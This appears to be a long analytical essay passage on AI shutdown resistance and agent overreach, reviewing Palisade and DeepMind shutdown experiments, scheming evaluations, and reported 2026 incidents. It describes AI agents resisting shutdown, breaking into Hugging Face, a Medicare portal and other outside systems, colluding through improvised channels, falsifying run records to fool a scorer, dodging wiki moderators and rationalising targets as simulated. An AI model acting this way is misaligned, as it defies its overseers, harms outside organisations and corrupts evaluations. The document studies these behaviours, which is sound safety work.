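This result is weaker than it looks, because the team raised the stakes only after finding a wording that every run obeyed, and so firm an instruction could easily hide a mild preference for survival. Adding the same threat to the plain instruction, which 16% of runs already disobeyed, would have been more informative because a small increase in disobedience would have been visible. Palisade did something closer to this in its early experiments, warning models that the machine held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Resistance rose substantially in every model it tested, but Palisade cautioned that the models had probably recognised such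 an unrealistic threat as fiction. The DeepMind team accepts that both sets of results leave room for a mild preference against shutdown.

In the last experiment, resisting shutdown could no longer help the model complete the task. The team restored its original instructions, let the model finish the problems and submit its answers, and only then asked it to shut down. All three models complied every time, in 1,000 runs for Gemini and 500 each for the other two. Gemini had complied in only 7% of runs when the shutdown came before it had submitted its answers.

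An agent that wanted to stay on for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after submitting its answers as before, so this result is the study's best evidence against a strong general drive to stay on, at least in these models. It does not establish narrow instrumental reasoning as the cause, though, because moving the shutdown to the end also made it look much less like a puzzle and more like an ordinary request.

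### Why the two teams' results differ

DeepMind's wording eliminated the resistance in all three of its models, while Palisade still found some even under strict instructions. The difference in scoring can't explain this, because DeepMind counted more kinds of behaviour as failures and so should have recorded more of them than Palisade.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, which accounts for most of the resistance that remained despite Palisade's instructions. Both teams tested o3, and Palisade's plain instruction in the user's message had already brought its resistance rate down to 2%.

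Much of the rest comes from the wording of the instructions. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its version of the experiment and found that they worked less well than the team's own. A small replication also supports this. In a one-week project run by BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety, a participant tested o4-mini using Palisade's code and counting method. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs. Palisade had found 23.4% in a larger sample, which is close enough given the uncertainty. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, the model never resisted in 100 runs.

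So for this model, changing the wording is enough to produce DeepMind's result in Palisade's own environment. But the participant changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so we can't tell which change caused the result. It might have been the statement of priority or the explanation of how to comply. If it was mostly the explanation, some of the apparent resistance was just confusion about what the user wanted.

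The true failure rate may also be above zero even when no failures are observed. If an event never happens in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. This is 3% for 100 runs, 0.6% for 500 and 0.3% for 1,000. The DeepMind team doesn't claim that its instructions are generally robust, and thinks resistance could return in a modified environment or a large enough sample.

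The two teams also disagree less about motive than the published exchanges might suggest. The title of Palisade's paper attributes shutdown resistance to incomplete tasks, and the abstract describes models that subvert a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Palisade has not claimed that a general wish to survive explains the results. Both teams think the unfinished maths matters, but they disagree about how reassuring that is.

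### Narrow reasoning or a general drive

The longest argument about this was in the comments under the DeepMind post, where a critic objected to the word "ambiguity". On the critic's account, the models worked out that avoiding shutdown would help with their goal, but gave more weight to the instructions once these were explicit enough. The critic argued that anyone can patch a particular behaviour by forbidding it, but nobody can list every unwanted action that might help a model with its goal. The instruction about shutdown would not, for example, stop the same model from reporting its user to the government. The critic also expected instrumental reasoning to grow stronger as developers use more reinforcement learning on long tasks.

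In reply, one of the post's authors distinguished narrow instrumental reasoning from a general drive to self-preservation, and argued that narrow reasoning and instruction-following are together enough to explain everything in the experiment. A general drive might also exist, but the experiment provides no evidence of one.

The critic saw no need for a separate general drive. A system that starts each session with a new goal and no memory of the last one can still work out each time that being switched off would hinder that goal. It would then keep resisting shutdown and gathering resources, even without a lasting identity or goal. The critic therefore expected about the same risk from both kinds of system.

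The author thought the disagreement was about control over goals. If people can set a model's goal in each session, they can also add constraints that override it, such as never doing anything its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood the intent and the consequences. A goal that came from training and persisted between sessions would be harder to remove.

The experiment gives the author some support. Resistance vanished when the task was already complete, as narrow reasoning predicts, and three models always obeyed a sufficiently clear instruction. But that instruction was specific. It named shutdown, ranked it above everything else and explained how to comply, and the team wrote it after reading Gemini's reasoning when it failed. Another commenter doubted that a general statement, such as one telling the model that its real goal is to obey the user's intent, would have had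 the same effect. The author agreed, because the user's intent is unclear to the model in such a strange situation, and the model sometimes infers that the real test is to get round the shutdown.

That is a large concession, because a broad constraint of the kind the author proposes is most useful in situations nobody foresaw, where a model is also most likely to misjudge what its creators would want. The author also proposed putting the constraint in the system prompt, where Palisade found that an instruction to allow shutdown worked less well. The BlueDot replication suggests that the right wording can overcome this problem, at least for o4-mini and when the user's message changes as well. Even so, a developer could not have relied on simply putting a sensible rule in the system prompt.

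Testing a model with instructions can also show only so much about goals that didn't come from instructions. One commenter suggested repeating the experiment with a goal instilled by training instead of the maths task. In another reply, someone on the DeepMind side accepted that resistance would probably be stronger in that case.

The critic is right that repeated narrow reasoning can cause as many incidents as a general drive. Suppose 10,000 agents each face a shutdown before finishing their work, and each has a 0.3% chance of resisting, the highest rate compatible with DeepMind's 1,000 clean runs. The expected number of incidents is 30, whether each agent worked out a reason to resist for itself or they all share a lasting wish to survive.

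However, the claim that the overall risk is about the same goes too far. An agent whose goal lasts only one session gains nothing from hiding resources for a later copy of itself, or from behaving well today so that people will trust it with more tomorrow. An agent with a lasting goal might gain from both. The DeepMind models also stopped resisting shutdown once they had submitted their answers, whereas a general drive to survive would have persisted. And if a model resists only because its task is unfinished, a developer can remove the incentive without changing the model, for instance by saving its answers as it goes or by counting an interrupted run as a success.

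These differences shrink as tasks get longer. An agent with a month-long assignment has reasons to secure resources and avoid interruption for that month, and several agents working towards the same long-term result could have reasons to help one another. The author's distinction matters a good deal for a ten-minute task, but the critic's argument is much stronger for an assignment such as running a business indefinitely, because narrow reasoning about that assignment would lead to most of the same actions as a general drive.

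### Prompts that stress the goal

The maths task gives a model a goal and an obstacle without stressing the goal's importance. Other tests of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, often stress it. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2026) describes research that Google DeepMind published in early March 2026, but doesn't give the paper's title. According to Kahn, the researchers traced earlier findings of blackmail and other covert resistance to shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the original goal. Without that language, the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The researchers added that businesses almost never write such prompts.

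Emphasis on the goal could raise V, the value the model puts on success, relative to everything else. Or the model could read the emphasis as permission to set ordinary limits aside, as a junior employee might if the boss said that nothing else mattered this week. Either way, the behaviour depends on instructions written for that task, which fits narrow reasoning better than a drive that persists across tasks.

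Two further Google DeepMind studies, both from May 2026, broadly agree. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) put Gemini models through 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and the rate tended to fall close to zero when the researchers made the simulations more realistic and removed hints that encouraged misbehaviour. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used real coding tasks from Google's safety research that gave models an opportunity to weaken their safeguards. It found no scheming unless a prompt gave the model a hidden goal or urged it to act more like an independent agent. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the same team reports that, of ten prompts that urged independence without supplying a hidden goal, only two led to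 any scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Results from outside Google are less reassuring. *SchemeArena* (2026) varied goals and pressure separately and found that an explicit long-term goal was the main cause of scheming, with rates of 74% to 81% in four models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some scheming also occurred without a stated goal or pressure. The study doesn't directly contradict DeepMind's finding, because it tested older models and because giving a model a long-term goal differs from stressing the importance of a short task, but it does make "almost nothing" hard to apply to models in general.

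Some details in the Gram study are also hard to explain purely by the task. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. The threat concerned the model's future and had little to do with whether it could finish the summary, so usefulness to the task doesn't obviously explain the drop. A mild preference for survival could explain it, and so could role-play, which the DeepMind team considers one of the two main causes of the sabotage it saw. A Gemini model that recognises a scenario as fiction tends to play along and may take the part of a misaligned AI. Deleting a description of the model as a powerful agentic AI in a sandbox reduced sabotage further in this scenario, which is some evidence for role-play.

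The other main cause was excessive goal-seeking, in which Gemini pursued an assigned goal without enough regard for limits the user had left unstated. This tendency appeared to be stronger in more capable models. The DeepMind author in the exchange above had expected goals and constraints to become easier to specify as models improved, because better models would understand them correctly. Better understanding may still help with written constraints, but the Gram results suggest that more capable models are not automatically better at respecting unwritten ones, which make up most of the limits on an ordinary task.

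Emphasis on the goal also doesn't explain every case. Models have blackmailed people in tests that gave them no goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and have protected other models from shutdown when no prompt stressed the importance of the task.

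## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Palisade designed its experiment so that a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish its sums. In July 2026, OpenAI mistakenly put many of its own agents in a similar position by giving them tasks that nobody could complete within the rules. Several hundred of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

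The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent received one program with one known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents and meant each to work alone. Some of the problems have no solution, because the flaw gives an attacker no way to reach the flag. The test's creators didn't intend this, and they estimate that it affects 30–40% of the programs.

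The agents got past the limits OpenAI had set, contacted one another through an improvised message board and then attacked Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records for 7 to 13 July. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

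### From an impossible task to an outside company

An agent with an impossible task had almost no chance of passing by the permitted route, so it had a strong reason to look for another. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have stopped there if they had wanted only the answer.

But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also check each run's record to confirm that the agent had used the intended flaw, so a correct flag obtained another way would not count. Some agents feared that just having seen the flag had disqualified them, and called themselves "poisoned". To get the scorer to accept a flag they already had, the agents wanted to know how it worked. Hugging Face might hold records of other attempts at the test, with clues about the scoring, and some agents thought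 it might even host part of the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason they gave for joining:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials the agents could share | 66 |
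| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

When the AI analysts had to choose one main reason per agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The two leading reasons also overlap, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

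The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "failed metagame" and says it didn't improve the agents' scores. The attack could still have been a means of passing, because on Ward and colleagues' definition an agent's intentions depend on what it expects, even if that expectation is mistaken.

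The agents' goal, though, was to pass the test, which isn't quite what OpenAI had asked for. An agent that cared about carrying out the intended attack would have had no use for a way to fool the scorer. Of the opening section's explanations for the billing agent's behaviour, the closest is that training left the system aiming for high marks. The agents' reasoning was narrow in that it concerned one test and its scorer.

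If agents overstepped because they were stuck, those with solvable tasks should have played little part. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These are 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Of the evidence from the incident, this comes closest to the first of the four tests, removing the benefit. The comparison is confounded, however, because an agent that solves its problem stops early and has less time to find the board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also shows that agents that could work longer were more likely to take part.

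One agent that coordinated much of the research on the scorer hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own runs, and their stated reason was always to trick the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents tried to deceive people. A system protecting a lasting goal of its own would have had more reason to hide from people than from a scorer.

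### They knew it was out of bounds

In the maths experiment, Gemini often mistook the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly made no such mistake. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In samples of 10 to 30 records, Wijk and colleagues often found agents acknowledging that the attack was unauthorized, and found none that had concluded it was an intended part of the task. Another agent noted that the attack was out of scope, but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it.

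A few agents refused to take part, and others objected only to particular acts. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found and shared the stolen Hugging Face credentials. The agents' scruples were inconsistent and seldom stopped the attack.

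Repetition, the last of the four tests, is hard to apply here. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Such a high rate would normally rule out chance, but these agents were reading one another's messages, and a single agent's discovery brought in hundreds of others, so they can't count as 533 independent runs.

### Working for the group

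Many agents had no clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and hoped to find something worth sharing. OpenAI says that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access, information and credentials for the group. One observed that it had started with an exploit challenge and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

This is closer to Bostrom's convergence thesis than anything in the maths experiment. A single agent with a specific problem to solve can ignore whatever doesn't help with it, but a group with hundreds of different problems has reason to collect whatever would help with most of them, and broad access is an obvious candidate. This can happen without the individual agents having a general drive to seek power, as long as they are willing to work for the group. That willingness is hard to explain by its usefulness to their own tasks.

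Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. The group wanted to run experiments that could ruin an agent's own attempt, and the agent would often have stopped running before the results could help it. Coordinators looked for volunteers with little of their computing budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent reasoned that its contribution would help its peers, that it would never see the result, and that contributing would be altruistic. Such an experiment could only lower the agent's own chance of success, so its own task gave it no instrumental reason to volunteer.

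Many of the volunteers thought they were poisoned and had little to lose. One that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Having nothing to lose would explain why the agent saw little downside to the sacrifice, but it still needed some reason to make it.

Agents that believed they could still pass were more careful. The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments prepared an ambitious version of its own, but deleted it minutes before submitting. It had estimated that the experiment carried a risk of more than 10% to its task and decided that the benefit was too small. This agent's concern for its peers therefore had limits. Still, most agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. Explicit trades were rare, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

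### Preference, habit or miscalculation

The agents may have had a final preference for their peers' success, and some of their reasoning suggests this. But such reasoning is weak evidence of a motive, and only 21 of the 100 agents in the table mentioned helping peers or the group as a reason for joining.

Training may also explain the unauthorised cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the behaviour began when the models generalised from this. It found rare cases in earlier training runs of agents using improvised channels without the tool, and it says that training then reinforced the behaviour. Serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, became much more frequent over one run that contributed to the research model.

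A trained habit of cooperating would also explain why agents joined whatever work was under way on the board without much thought about whether it would help them. One volunteer wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." In another case OpenAI describes, an agent held back from an act it recognised as unauthorised until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. This was partly a scope error, because another agent on the same test had no authority to permit anything.

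The agents may also have miscalculated. Some could have expected to benefit from the group's discoveries, which was reasonable early in a run, when a general method of fooling the scorer would have helped everyone. An agent about to stop running would have been wrong to expect this, but several volunteers wrote plainly that they would gain nothing. They were more clearly mistaken in believing that they were poisoned, since they already had flags that would have passed. This error made it seem that they had almost nothing to lose by sacrificing themselves, but it didn't give them a reason to help anyone.

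Habit has the best support of the three, because there is evidence for it both from training and from what the agents wrote. In practice, though, a habit may differ little from a preference. Cooperation could have started as something useful and become a final goal, as collecting keys did in Thorstad's example. To test for the difference, an experimenter could give an agent that has finished its own task a chance to help a peer by some unfamiliar means, with no request and no message board. A fixed routine would probably fail there, while an agent with a preference for its peer's success would look for a way to help. The OpenAI agents invented quite elaborate ways of helping one another, which is some evidence against a very simple habit.

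### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI calls attempts to cheat by looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, whereas Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the scorer mattered more than obtaining answers. The two views are closer than they sound, since nearly all the agents in the table mentioned both aims, and OpenAI says that many continued the attack days after obtaining the right flag because of what they believed about the scorer. The difference in emphasis still matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped an agent that already had its flag, but telling it truthfully how the scorer worked might have.

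The two reports also differ in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page report includes the events before and after the attack, while the 91-page report from METR and Redwood concentrates on a single week. OpenAI could also examine how its models had been trained. OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents.

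OpenAI's training evidence suggests that the overreach may have been partly a habit. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent gained administrator rights that nobody had offered it, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. An agent with that history might start looking for a workaround whenever its tools fail, and only then reason about what the workaround is useful for. Narrow instrumental reasoning would then be a better explanation of why the agents chose Hugging Face than of why they started looking for a workaround.

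After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the setting, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software. The agents in July also had no acceptable way to give up, and OpenAI says it is now expanding training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

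### Investigating motives after an incident

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days on site and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These AI analysts made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a long time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators warn that this may have made the attacking agents' reasoning look better, and their coordination more impressive, than they really were. The evidence of altruism is especially vulnerable to this bias because it consists largely of short extracts that the analysts selected.

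OpenAI also barred the investigators from examining how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators did not check OpenAI's claims about training either, so the best evidence that the behaviour was a trained habit comes from the company alone. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

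METR had asked for much more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It proposed that AI companies record incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would ask what motives drove the misbehaviour, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents would have gone further. They would then try to trace those motives to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned remedy would remove the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, recreate the situation, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months.

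The proposal responds to more than one incident. In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents involving agents from major AI developers. The Decoder describes them as cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes them as overreach, deception or both. An agent that invents a result and an agent that takes extra access may have quite different reasons, so the total is little evidence of how often agents overreach because it helps with the task. The newsletter also reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. This percentage excludes failed runs, so it could be high simply because few agents succeeded honestly.

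The most informative experiment on the Hugging Face agents would be to give the research model the same impossible tasks, tell it that the scorer checks only the flag, and see whether it still tries to reach outside systems. If it submitted the flag and stopped, the false belief about the scorer would explain most of the attack. But Wijk and colleagues never had access to that model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available for such a test, but it made up only about one in twenty of the attackers.

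## Agents that entered real systems while looking up data or doing an exercise

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing a security exercise, and most of them knew the company was not part of it. OpenAI then searched its earlier runs for similar behaviour and found an agent that had broken into an Australian government website during ordinary research.

### A question about medical spending

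In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was researching public medical spending at the time. OpenAI described the task more broadly, telling the Australian magazine Information Age that its models had been trying to look up answers and statistics for questions about Australia (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The two descriptions are compatible, and neither includes breaking into a system.

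Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, adds that the agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it some information. It obtained both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency responsible for the portal that the agent had read parts of the internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but that there was no evidence it had seen patients' records.

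In September, Marles had said the agent's contact with the institute and two other websites appeared "entirely normal". If the later timeline is right, this description was too generous, even though the agent's attempt at the institute failed.

As in the shutdown experiment, the permitted routes failed and p₀ was close to zero, so a break-in was worth nearly the full value of the answer, even if the question was trivial. But a refusal should raise C as well as lower p₀, because it also means that the agent may not go further. An agent that treats every refusal as a technical fault responds only to the lower p₀, so it will try hardest to get in where someone has denied it access.

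The agent could also have reported that the figure wasn't public. Whether it would have counted that as success probably depends on how such answers were scored in training.

The order of events suggests that the agent was trying to get the data and would take it from any agency that had it. The test file is harder to explain this way, because writing a file to a server reveals nothing about medical spending. The agent may have written it as a step towards getting the data, or out of a habit learned in training, where OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round an interface that blocked them. OpenAI could help distinguish these explanations by repeating the question with the figure freely available.

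### A dormant wiki and an abandoned account

OpenAI's agents also shared answers on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 of the agents' posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page (Fortune, 2026). The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had noticed it and shut the agents down.

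An agent stuck on a question has an obvious reason to read other agents' answers, but less reason to post its own, since that helps somebody else. The Hugging Face agents shared discoveries in the same way. The best-supported explanation in that case is a trained habit of cooperation, which would also fit the wiki posts. The agent that posted the workaround treated the moderators' deletions as an obstacle to get round, much as the other agent had treated the Medicare portal's refusals.

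OpenAI classified the wiki episode as misalignment. It had classified the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because the attack had affected the security of OpenAI and other organisations, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* explains. This distinction is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond, but it sorts incidents by the damage they did, not by whether the agents had permission.

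One OpenAI agent seems to have judged its own conduct by a similar standard. It spent test cryptocurrency from an account it did not own, after reasoning that the funds were abandoned. Developers use test cryptocurrency to try out software, and it normally has no market value, so the agent may well have been right that nobody would miss it. But the agent had no permission to spend the funds, even if doing so was harmless. It had also presumably noticed that the funds belonged to somebody else, since it called them abandoned, so this doesn't look like a simple scope error.

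If an agent relies on its own estimate of harm instead of permission, C is close to zero for any act that looks harmless, so even a tiny benefit to the task justifies it. The agent knows little about the consequences when it estimates the harm, and it has an incentive to underestimate it. The Medicare portal held no personal records, and Marles called the impact relatively minor. Even so, the break-in led to a government taskforce and a forensic investigation, which an agent looking at a statistics server could hardly have foreseen.

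These incidents don't show how often a blocked look-up ends in a break-in. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, but an incident count depends on what the reviewers looked for, and runs in which an agent was refused and gave up go unnoticed. Outsiders also keep finding more cases. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand", though CTech, an Israeli technology news site, noted that the company did not immediately explain what it had known about the agents on the wiki.

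### Exercises with accidental internet access

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

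All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had not told the models which systems were in scope. It had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | Obstacle in the exercise | How the model described the real systems | Outcome |
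|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | A sealed replica of the internet, with targets for other competitors | Broke into one company's system, recognised it as real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Part of the exercise | Took over an outside machine and read one person's information; stopped when its token budget ran out |
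| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag on its target | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Downloaded user data and, in one run, deleted a user account; stopped after losing access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan required an account on a public software repository | A simulated internet | Its malicious package ran on 15 outside machines; it also entered a security company's database |

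In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief. It had told the models that there was no internet, so they assumed anything they could reach was part of the exercise. On this account, their overreach was a scope error and largely Anthropic's fault. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It had since restarted the recorded runs from chosen points, changed what the models saw, and checked whether they still did the same thing. This comes close to applying the four tests to a real incident.

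### The research model's mistake

A false belief explains the internal research model's behaviour fairly well. After losing its target, the model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had found was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run and showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the systems it had found.

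Later in the original run, the model recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic had found this encouraging, but when it replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The model never stopped when the name belonged to a fictional company. It always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement that the company was real into its reasoning. So the model's belief about whether the company was real strongly affected what it did, but seeing a real company's name seldom changed that belief.

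The model may have come to believe its surroundings were simulated partly because that belief let it continue. It labelled 31% of the evidence from its testing as signs of a real system, whereas a separate instance, shown the same evidence piece by piece, labelled 66% that way. In another replay, Anthropic offered the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. In every run from the point where it lost its target, the model gave up within four turns. So it had lacked an acceptable way to finish, and had no particular wish to attack anyone. The early Opus 4.6, which never called its surroundings simulated, had a similar problem. It tried to give up, found that the command didn't work, and tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic has examined this incident in less depth, but the attempts to quit make it unlikely that the model wanted access for its own sake.

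### Continuing after recognising a real company

The four Opus 4.7 runs are different because the model identified its target as real in all of them and carried on. The exercise's fictional target had nearly the same name as an existing company, and the model wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website with real users. In July, Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the model having assumed that the real company was part of the exercise.

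In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model had a different false belief, that it was authorised. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript to ask, the model claimed authorisation in 75% of its answers. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always admitted that it did not. The model raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

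The replays also distinguished the effects of the two beliefs. Evidence that the company was a long-established business hardly changed how often the model accessed its systems (67% of replays, compared with 69% without that evidence). A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than tampering. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

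Opus 4.7 stopped once it was clearly told the limits, so its overreach may have been a scope error. But, as with the billing agent, a model that had never cared about permission might also have stopped, and Opus 4.7's answers fit this second explanation slightly better. It knew enough to see that nobody had authorised the attack, and it said so after one further question. An agent that had honestly misunderstood its assignment should have had some basis for its belief, but Opus 4.7 was relying on a shared name and the fact that it could reach the site.

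### Mythos 5 and the convenient simulation

The Mythos 5 incident worries Anthropic most. The model planned to publish malicious software in PyPI, a public repository of Python packages, and wait for the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to create a PyPI account, and it thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to get money to pay for one. This is a small-scale example of Bostrom's thesis, since money is useful for nearly any goal and the model sought it in order to find one flag. However, the attempts to get money were brief, and Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the exercise. The model eventually used a free email service and published its package.

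Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a genuine attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated and treated most evidence to the contrary as part of the simulation. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters.

Anthropic showed each output from the run, without the earlier context, to fresh instances of Mythos 5. They judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the original model's developer had told it that there was no internet. Suppose that this assurance made the odds of a simulation 99 to 1, and that a typical output was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation.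 After one such output, the odds of a simulation are 99 to 4, or 96%. After four, they are 99 to 256, and the internet is probably real. The true shift would be slower, because if a simulation is well made, all its outputs will look real. But this run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and after reaching the internet the model never systematically tested whether it was real.

Sincerely believing that the targets were simulated would also not fully excuse the model. If q is its own estimate of the probability that a target is real, and H is the weight it gives to attacking a real target, the expected harm adds q × H to C. Anthropic once asked the model for q, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Across similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced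 its actions in only 7%. A model that gave proper weight to harming strangers would not accept a 5% chance of doing so to finish an exercise.

Anthropic tested whether the professed belief controlled the model's behaviour by replaying the moment when the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan. When Anthropic added realistic evidence, the model acknowledged more often that the target might be real (88% of replays, up from 11%), but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

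So whether a target was real did affect Mythos 5's behaviour, but the model stopped only when it was nearly certain that the target was real. Its remarks that a target "might" be real may also have had little connection to its actual estimate of how likely that was. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity found weak signs of unspoken doubt, which the company treats as inconclusive.

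The model also tended to continue with whatever it was already doing. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns of its own activity. This tendency is closer to a habit. Misunderstanding the rule can't explain the drop, because the rule hadn't changed, and a model weighing the reminder against the value of the flag should have given it roughly the same weight three turns later. Anthropic saw the same tendency in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the research model.

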